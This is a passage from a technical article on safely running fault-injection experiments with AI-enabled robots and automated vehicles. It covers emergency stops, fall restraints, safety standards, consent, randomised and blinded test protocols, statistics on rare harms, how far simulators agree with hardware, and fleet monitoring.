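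Limits like these can't prevent harm that depends on the situation. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist Alexander Robey argues that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough for older robots but isn't for AI-enabled ones. A robot that pours boiling water onto someone's hand may stay within every limit on speed and force. Robey and his colleagues recommend safety checks at several points in the system, so that one failure is less likely to defeat them all, though in a test it is simpler to keep boiling water out of the room.

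A fence keeps people out, and a sensor on its gate can stop the robot when someone enters. The gate has to be far enough away that the robot stops before the person reaches it:

minimum distance = walking speed × time the robot takes to stop + allowance for an outstretched arm

Machine designers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the first term is 0.8 metres. If an introduced error makes the robot pick up a heavier object and take a full second to stop, the term rises to 1.6 metres. The experimenter should therefore measure stopping time under the worst error in the test. ISO's draft standard for service robots (2024) also requires designers who use standard data on approach speeds to consider whether the data suit elderly people and children.

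This distance is enough for a fixed arm but not for a robot that can travel, fall over or throw things. Mechanical stops can limit an arm's range even if its software fails. A solid screen can stop a cup that would fly through a wire fence.

### When cutting power is dangerous

The emergency stop should have its own button and circuit, so that it works even if the software being tested has frozen. It can cut power immediately (a category 0 stop) or bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power (category 1). Either usually works for a fixed arm with good brakes.

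Stopping an arm is more complicated when it is holding or pressing on something. Some grippers need power to keep their grip, so cutting the power makes them drop the load. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, its brakes may lock and keep the hand there. ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, has separate clauses on power loss, position holding and trapping (ISO, 2025). The experimenter should cut the power in each position the arm will pass through, while it carries the real load over an empty floor, and make sure that staff know how to free a trapped person.

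A balancing robot needs power to stay upright. IEEE's study group distinguishes mobile robots that settle into a stable pose when turned off from those that need active control to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid could cause a fall more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the robot is 1.6 metres tall, is leaning 5° from vertical when it loses power, and falls like a rigid pole. It would hit the floor about 1.2 seconds later, with its head moving at almost 7 metres per second. A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and fall differently, but a person beside it would still have very little time to move.

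A controlled stop is better if the robot can crouch or sit before the power goes off. But crouching requires a working balance controller, which the introduced error may have disrupted, so the emergency stop would depend on software it is supposed to be independent of. A separate, simpler controller for crouching would reduce this problem, but early tests still need a fall restraint, usually a rope from an overhead frame.

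The rope and frame have to bear much more than the robot's weight. If a 68 kg robot drops 20 cm before the rope tightens and then stops over another 10 cm, the average force on the rope is three times the robot's weight, or about 2,000 newtons, and the peak force is higher. A shorter rope reduces the drop but is more likely to hold the robot up when it would otherwise have fallen.

Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* tells workers to stay out of the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop mode or has no power. With a humanoid, staff should also wait until it is lying still or hanging safely from its restraint.

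### Operators and stopping rules

An operator can't supervise a test well while taking notes or fixing the software. One person should watch the robot with a hand near the stop button, and another should run the experiment. Shifts should be short, since the operator in the Uber crash had stopped watching the road on a route the cars had driven thousands of times.

Operators can practise on harmless errors, which also lets the team measure their reaction times. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 27 metres in the 1.8 seconds a typical driver takes to react. If an error could cause a collision within that distance, the test needs automatic protection, whoever is driving.

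The team should write its stopping rules before the first run, because people who have spent weeks preparing a test will be tempted to explain away a warning sign. Rules for a physical robot might be:

- **End the run** if the gripper leaves its permitted area, the force reaches the trigger level, or the robot puts weight on its fall restraint.
- **End the session** if someone enters the danger area, a protection fails to respond, or the same unexplained movement happens twice.
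- **Suspend the whole experiment** if anyone is hurt, or if an outcome is worse than the hazard analysis predicted.

Only a person outside the test team should be able to restart a suspended experiment. The analysis also has to account for runs that are stopped early, since they leave less time for later errors to occur.

### When a protection prevents the outcome

A good safeguard stops the robot just before it might hurt someone, so the experimenter never learns whether it would have. Leaving out these runs would make the robot look safer than it is, because operators step in when danger is greatest. Counting every intervention as an injury would exaggerate the danger.

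Suppose an experimenter runs 200 matched pairs, and these are the invented results:

| | With introduced error | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the dummy | 2 | 1 |
| Operator stopped the robot | 30 | 10 |
| Neither | 168 | 189 |

If none of the interventions prevented a contact, the contact rates would have been 1% with the error and 0.5% without it. If all of them did, the rates would have been 16% and 5.5%. The interventions may have been necessary in one group but not the other, so the error could have lowered the contact rate by as much as 4.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 15.5. The interventions alone therefore don't show whether the error made contact more likely.

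An operator who knows that a run contains an error will probably press the stop button sooner. The operator should therefore not know which runs contain one, and a second person who does know should stand by with another stop button. The log should record who stopped the robot, because the second person's stops will still have this bias.

As with takeovers on the road, the experimenter can then continue each stopped run in simulation, with the protection switched off. If 12 of the 30 stopped runs with the error end in contact, and 2 of the 10 without it, the estimated rates become 7% and 1.5%. These estimates are much more informative, but they depend on the simulator. Simulated cameras may produce cleaner images than real ones, which would make the robot look too safe, and a simulated person who never steps back would make it look too dangerous. To check for such biases, the experimenter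 can also simulate the endings of runs that nobody stopped and compare them with the real endings. These will mostly be the less dangerous runs, so good agreement doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate in an emergency.

An instrumented dummy can measure the actual force when the robot hits it. But a dummy doesn't flinch, grab the arm or pull its hand away, so a slow squeeze can look worse than it would be for an alert adult, although the dummy's stillness may be realistic for someone asleep. Perception software may also fail to recognise the dummy as a person, and the robot will then behave differently around it. The experimenter can check this without moving the robot by comparing the software's output for the dummy with its output for recordings of real people.

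Protections such as speed limits can also change how errors compound before anyone intervenes. Suppose a policy chooses its actions in chunks lasting 0.8 seconds and can't respond to a new image until each chunk ends. The gripper travels 80 cm per chunk at 1 metre per second, but only 20 cm at 0.25 metres per second. The slower test gives the robot more chances per metre to correct an error, so it may underestimate how far the error would grow at normal speed. Repeating the test with a dummy at several speeds would show whether errors grow more at higher speeds, but extrapolating beyond the fastest safe speed is guesswork.

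A fall restraint has a similar effect if the rope steadies the robot. A force sensor on the rope can record when it tightens. The experimenter can then count each time as a loss of balance, but in some of those cases the robot would have regained its footing without help.

### What the standards cover

No single standard covers experiments that deliberately introduce errors, and researchers don't always use the standards that exist. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards in research lagged behind the technology.

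The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its second part includes requirements for protecting operators during functional testing. It assumes that the people present are working adults and that public access is restricted, so a study that invites volunteers to sit beside an arm may fall outside it. It also doesn't cover the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a moving platform.

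ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those in homes. In June 2026, ISO listed a new edition, which would replace the 2014 edition, as a final draft awaiting approval. The 2024 draft has sections on power failure, autonomous decisions and instability while carrying loads, and an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h and sets no requirements for robots in road traffic.

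None of these standards fully covers balancing robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial workplaces, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap for humanoids and other robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change. It will not cover use in homes, or loads such as acids and molten metal.

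ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the committee was aiming to publish ISO 25785-1 around May 2028. Humanoids may start working outside safety cages before then. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects this within 18 months, though such forecasts are uncertain. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China's industry ministry has proposed writing its own standards by 2028, including methods for testing and evaluation. Prather's slide deck *The Future of Humanoid Standards* describes the IEEE group's call for new tests of stability and falling. Until such tests exist, experimenters have to justify their own fall restraints and exclusion zones.

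Three documents are more relevant to self-driving vehicles:

- **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. It asks developers to look for unknown dangerous scenarios as well as testing known ones. Hazards from malfunctions, such as a flipped bit, belong to a separate standard, ISO 26262.
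- **UL 4600**, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. It sets no pass mark. An experimenter could write a similar argument for the test itself, covering the error device, the operators and the protections.
- **SAE J3018** gives guidance on road tests of prototypes with a test driver in the vehicle, including how to train that driver.

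SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (J3018, 2020) doesn't cover simulation, closed courses or remote supervision. SAE International thought too little was known about remote test driving to offer even preliminary guidance, so J3018 would not have covered a driverless taxi like Cruise's. It also leaves out data collection, apart from a reminder that companies should keep records investigators can use after a crash. DIN Media, a standards retailer, still listed the 2020 edition as current in May 2026.

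### Permits and consent

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but road tests often need a permit. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles can withdraw permission, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the October 2023 crash. Rules differ between states and countries, so a permit for one test site may not be valid at another.

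A permit to test a prototype also doesn't mean that other road users have agreed to take part in an experiment. Someone on a crosswalk may not know that the car is driving itself and can't consent to a test that deliberately delays its braking, so such tests belong on a closed track.

When people take part in a test, an ethics board should review the plan before the team recruits anyone. US federal rules require this for most human research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply the same rules to other studies. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that participants can give informed consent. A company that tests a robot with its own money may have no legal duty to seek such a review, but its staff face the same risks and may find it hard to refuse a manager who asks them to stand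 next to the robot.

Participants who know exactly when a robot will make a mistake won't react naturally. Researchers can instead ask them to consent beforehand to some runs containing an error, without telling them which, and let them stop at any time. The errors should be harmless, such as a robot handing over the wrong empty cup. The researchers can then use the participants' reaction times to make simulated people more realistic, although participants may react faster to a dangerous error, such as a robot spilling boiling water.

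## Running the experiment on real robots and vehicles

An experimenter can't replay a run exactly on a real machine. The gripper starts a millimetre to one side, the motors are warmer than before, and sunlight has moved across the table. Two runs may therefore end differently even if the introduced error had no effect. In simulation, the experimenter can remove these differences by keeping matched runs identical up to a chosen moment, but on hardware they have to be balanced between the runs with the error and the runs without it.

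A robot's success rate can differ greatly between test sessions. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that folds T-shirts with two robot arms. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. If the researchers had run the policy normally before the reorganisation and with an introduced error afterwards, the error would have appeared to cause the whole drop.

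### Blocks and random order

The remedy is to divide the runs into blocks, each containing one run with the error and one without. Both runs use the same starting scene, the same robot and, as far as possible, the same hour of the day. A computer picks their order at random. Sharing a scene keeps an easy starting position from favouring one condition, and the random order protects against unnoticed changes between runs.

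In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies by running each one once from the same starting scene, in random order, before setting up the next scene. The operator moved the objects until they matched a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera image. The study covered 1,800 physical runs, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

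A robot's performance can change within a day of testing. For *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations where a robot arm runs policies around the clock, while trained networks classify each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. One policy attempted to open a drawer 450 times in about 11 hours. Its success rate was steady for the first 350 trials and then fell, which the researchers attribute to overheating motors. They now pause testing for 20 minutes every six hours. If a team ran all its trials with an introduced error last, it could mistake a drop caused by overheating for an effect of the error.

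Brakes cause the same problem on a test track because they heat up over repeated runs. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² and stops in 16.1 metres. If hot brakes reduce the deceleration to 6.5 m/s², it needs 17.3 metres. A perception delay of 0.08 seconds would add the same 1.2 metres. If all the runs with delayed perception come last, the delay will look more dangerous than it is.

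### The protocol

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend written success criteria, matched starting scenes, interleaved runs and evaluators who don't know which policy is running. A test of introduced errors can use the same practice, with added rules for interventions and exclusions:

1. Before the first run, write down the definition of harm, the number of runs, the analysis and the permitted reasons for excluding a run.
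2. Take a picture of each starting scene, and use it to rebuild the scene.
3. Pair the runs by scene, robot and day, and let a computer choose the order and keep it secret.
4. Let the robot work normally until the chosen moment, when the software either introduces the error or does nothing.
5. Log every time someone stops, touches or restarts the robot, or replaces a part.
6. Have someone who doesn't know the condition score the outcome.

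Vague success criteria leave room for bias. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, and tip over the cup while putting it down. Two considered the run a failure and one considered it a success. They recommend that the task's designer write the criteria and somebody else apply them, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.

If the robot drops its load before the chosen moment, the team can repeat the run without biasing the comparison, because the two conditions don't yet differ. Many runs may never reach that moment, as happened in CALVIN-MAX, and counting them would dilute the measured effect. On a track, the software can also check the car's speed just before the chosen moment and abandon the run if the speed is outside a set range.

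The repeats are fair only if nobody knows which condition each run belongs to. Otherwise an operator might reject more awkward starts in one condition than in the other.

### Hiding the condition

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare robot policies without knowing which ones they were running. The evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, and a central server gave them the network addresses of two unnamed policies. For each pair of runs, the evaluators matched the starting conditions, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, and chose the policy they preferred.

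The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. They also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs, which gave a reference ranking of all seven. The pairwise comparisons came closer to this ranking than a conventional test with 44 runs per policy on a fixed set of tasks. However, the pairwise comparisons had an advantage because the reference ranking came from the same tasks.

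An experimenter could adapt this system by sending the same policy twice, once with an error such as a delayed camera image. The evaluator would still be comparing two unnamed policies. Atreya and colleagues caution that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and *RoboColosseum* (2026) makes the same criticism. A software error avoids part of this problem because the server can introduce it the same way in every scene. The evaluators would have to agree to such errors beforehand, and the errors would have to be safe in every participating lab.

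Physical errors are harder to hide. If a motor shoves the gripper in half the runs, it can make the same sound and movement in the others without touching the gripper. Scorers can watch video that starts after the shove, but they may still guess from the gripper's position whether it was shoved.

### Scoring rare harm

Human scoring is more reliable for common outcomes than for rare ones. The Toyota team had a second group of people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs. The second group disagreed with the original result in 2.31% of cases on whether the robot had succeeded, and in 6.25% on more detailed questions. This is a minor problem when about half the runs succeed. But if a robot uses excessive force in only 3% of normal runs, a similar rate of mistakes could produce almost as many false reports as real ones. A force sensor with a fixed threshold is a better way to detect excessive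 force.

Policies with similar success rates can also differ in how much harm their failures could cause. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first policy's failures were mostly missed grasps and early drops. The second always picked up the bar, but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. If the robot were carrying a mug of hot tea, an early drop would probably be the more dangerous failure.

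Rules for excluding runs can remove the harm the experiment is meant to measure. In *AutoEval*, harsh contact with the scene often made a motor fail. The system then restarted the motor, repeated the trial and reported only trials without a motor failure. This may be acceptable for comparing success rates, but a test of harm needs to count the harsh contact. If an introduced error caused harsh contact in nine runs and the system repeated all nine, the final table might show none.

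A run should therefore count as soon as it reaches the chosen moment, even if the robot then breaks, an operator stops it or the error doesn't take effect. The team can still exclude a run for a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour, such as a power cut in the building. It should report how many runs it excluded from each condition and why.

### A result from 120 runs

Suppose a team tests a robot arm that puts dishes in a rack. In one run of each pair, the software shifts the arm's estimate of the rack's position by 3 cm. The outcome is whether the contact force exceeds a limit that the team set beforehand. These are the invented results:

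| | Excessive force | No excessive force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the error** | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| **With the error** | 9 | 51 | 60 |

The rate rises by 11.7 percentage points, from 3.3% to 15%. The team can use Fisher's exact test to check whether this could be chance. If the error makes no difference, the same 11 runs would have ended in excessive force under either condition. Randomly splitting the 120 runs into two groups of 60 would then put at least nine of those 11 in the same group about 5.3% of the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.053.

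This result is suggestive, but chance alone would produce such an uneven split in about one experiment out of 19. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 23 percentage points, so the error may add very little risk or a great deal. The interval just excludes zero while the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, because the two methods treat small counts differently. If the conclusion depends on which method is used, the evidence is too weak.

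Fisher's test also ignores the pairing, which an exact version of McNemar's test takes into account:

| Pairs with excessive force in both runs | Only with the error | Only without the error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |

The same totals can therefore give p-values above or below 0.05 depending on the test, so the team should choose its test before the first run.

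It would be better to do more runs. Even if the true rates were 3.3% and 15%, an experiment of this size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05 with Fisher's test. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 110 runs of each kind. The team should plan them as a new experiment or use a sequential test from the start.

Automation can make this many runs practical. One of Zhou and colleagues' stations completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three human interventions, so 220 runs would take around six hours. But a station that can close a drawer and move a plastic eggplant back to its place may not be able to sweep up a broken plate.

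The team should also record when the excessive force occurred because, as with the simulated pairs, a clear result would not by itself be evidence of compounding. If the excessive force occurred when the robot first touched the rack, a single error was enough to cause it. The first error may have led to others if the excessive force came only after the robot had missed the rack, tried again and caught the plate on its edge.

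### Does a simulator predict the effect of an error?

A team could save many physical runs if it knew that its simulator was accurate. A simulator that matches the robot's normal success rate may still be wrong about what happens after an error, as in this invented example:

| | Success without the error | Success with the error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real robot** | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
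| **Simulator A** | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| **Simulator B** | 95% | 74% | 21 points |

Simulator A reproduces normal work perfectly and misses almost the whole effect of the error. Simulator B makes the robot look too competent, but it is much better for studying this error. To make the comparison, the team introduces the same error at the same stage on the real robot and in simulation, from the same starting scenes, and calculates:

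prediction error = drop in simulation − drop on the real robot

The team should do the same for its measure of harm. If it adjusts the simulator to match some errors, it should keep others back for the final check.

The number of physical runs limits how precise this check can be. With 60 physical runs of each kind and the success rates above, the 95% margin of error on the real drop is about 16 percentage points, and adding simulated runs does not reduce it. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 615 physical runs of each kind. The team can learn more from each run by also comparing measurements such as peak force or the gripper's distance from its intended path.

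### How well simulation has matched hardware

Most published comparisons are of ordinary success rates. Zhou and colleagues compared their automated physical tests with tests run by people, running each of six policies 50 times per task. The average correlation was 0.942, where 1 is perfect agreement. SIMPLER, a simulator built to resemble the real scenes, was less reliable. It matched well on opening a drawer, but one policy that rarely put an eggplant in the sink in simulation did so often on the real arm. The simulator couldn't handle cloth, so there were no simulated results for folding it.

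They also tried predicting real performance from each policy's error on held-out demonstrations. Policies with lower error tended to perform worse, which fits the theory that a policy can imitate demonstrations closely and still go wrong when it controls the robot.

Some disagreements between simulation and hardware come from the rules of the test rather than the physics. In two of the Toyota team's tasks, every policy did better on the physical robot than in simulation, the opposite of what the team had expected. In one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit was probably too short. When the researchers applied the same limit to the physical runs, the success rate was similarly low. They could not explain the result for the other task, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table. They also changed the conditions differently in simulation and on hardware, so the study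 doesn't show whether the simulator predicts the effect of a change.

Similar success rates in simulation and on a real robot can be weak evidence that the robot behaves the same way in both. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that had to watch a video of a person and then carry out a related task. The best system succeeded in 16.3% of attempts in simulation and 14.0% on a real arm. More than four in five attempts failed in each setting, and the failures in simulation could have had different causes from those on the real arm.

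The EnvTrap experiment by Liu and colleagues rearranged objects so that a routine action became dangerous. For the three policies tested both in simulation and on hardware, the dangerous outcome was more common in the traps than in the harmless control scenes, by 83 percentage points in simulation and 81 on hardware. But the simulator overstated success in the safe scenes by about 30 points. Overall, it behaved like simulator B.

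The agreement is weaker for individual kinds of trap. These are averages for the three policies, with 60 runs behind each figure:

| Trap | Triggered in simulation | Triggered on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Grip too shallow | 92% | 63% |
| Held object moved too fast | 88% | 75% |
| Support removed from under an object | 88% | 83% |
| Door or similar part opened into an object | 77% | 77% |
| Heat-sensitive object put in a hot pan | 83% | 92% |
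| Object in the way of the arm | 83% | 93% |
| Hazardous material put in a microwave | 75% | 93% |

The simulator overestimated the danger most in the two traps that depend on how well the robot holds an object, and underestimated it in several others. These errors nearly cancelled out in the overall average. Friction and contact are hard to simulate, which may explain the results for grip. But there was only one physical task of each kind, so the particular objects could also be responsible. Liu and colleagues chose tasks whose hazards they could measure, repeat and reset safely, and a simulator may do worse on messier accidents.

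A learned world model is a network trained to predict what will happen after a robot acts, often as video. A team could use one as a simulator without programming the physics by hand. Liu and colleagues tested two models that can make such predictions as robot controllers, and both triggered more than 80% of the simulated traps. When the researchers asked models to predict the consequences of actions, accuracy was close to chance. These results are a reason to compare a world model's predictions with physical runs before using it to estimate harm, a comparison the tests didn't make.

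None of these hardware studies introduced an error partway through a run and then measured force, injury or damage. EnvTrap comes closest, but its traps were in place before each run began and it didn't measure severity. CARE's physical trials measured only completed tasks.

### Monitoring machines in use

A deployed fleet produces far more runs than a laboratory. If 1,000 household robots each do 20 jobs a day for 30 days, they complete 600,000 jobs. If nobody is injured, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one injury per 200,000 jobs, provided the jobs are independent and owners report every injury. Engineers can also use fleet logs to measure how often each kind of error occurs in normal use, which they need for importance sampling, and to find failures that nobody thought to simulate.

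Unlike a controlled experiment, monitoring doesn't assign errors at random. Robots make more errors in difficult homes and with worn parts, both of which can also cause harm in other ways, so monitoring can overstate the harm from errors. It can also understate that harm. If a robot slows down whenever it detects a slipping grasp, collisions after a slip may be mild, and slips will look harmless even though they would be dangerous if the robot didn't slow down.

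If robots upload data only after a collision, the company, like an accident investigator, has no data on runs without one, so it should also keep logs from a random sample of ordinary runs. Having each robot repeat a short standard task every week would help separate the effects of wear from those of changes in the work. Zhou and colleagues' stations gave consistent results over two months, so a repeated test can be stable enough to reveal a change.

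A company can run an experiment as part of its monitoring without introducing any errors. It can choose at random which robots first receive an update that might stop one error from leading to another, such as one that makes a robot stop after two failed grasps. If those robots then cause less damage than the robots still waiting for it, the update is probably the reason. Where machines get in each other's way, as Waymo's robotaxis did during the power cut, the company should randomly choose whole cities or sites to receive the update first. It shouldn't delay a fix for a known serious danger to create a comparison group, so this method suits updates whose benefit is uncertain.
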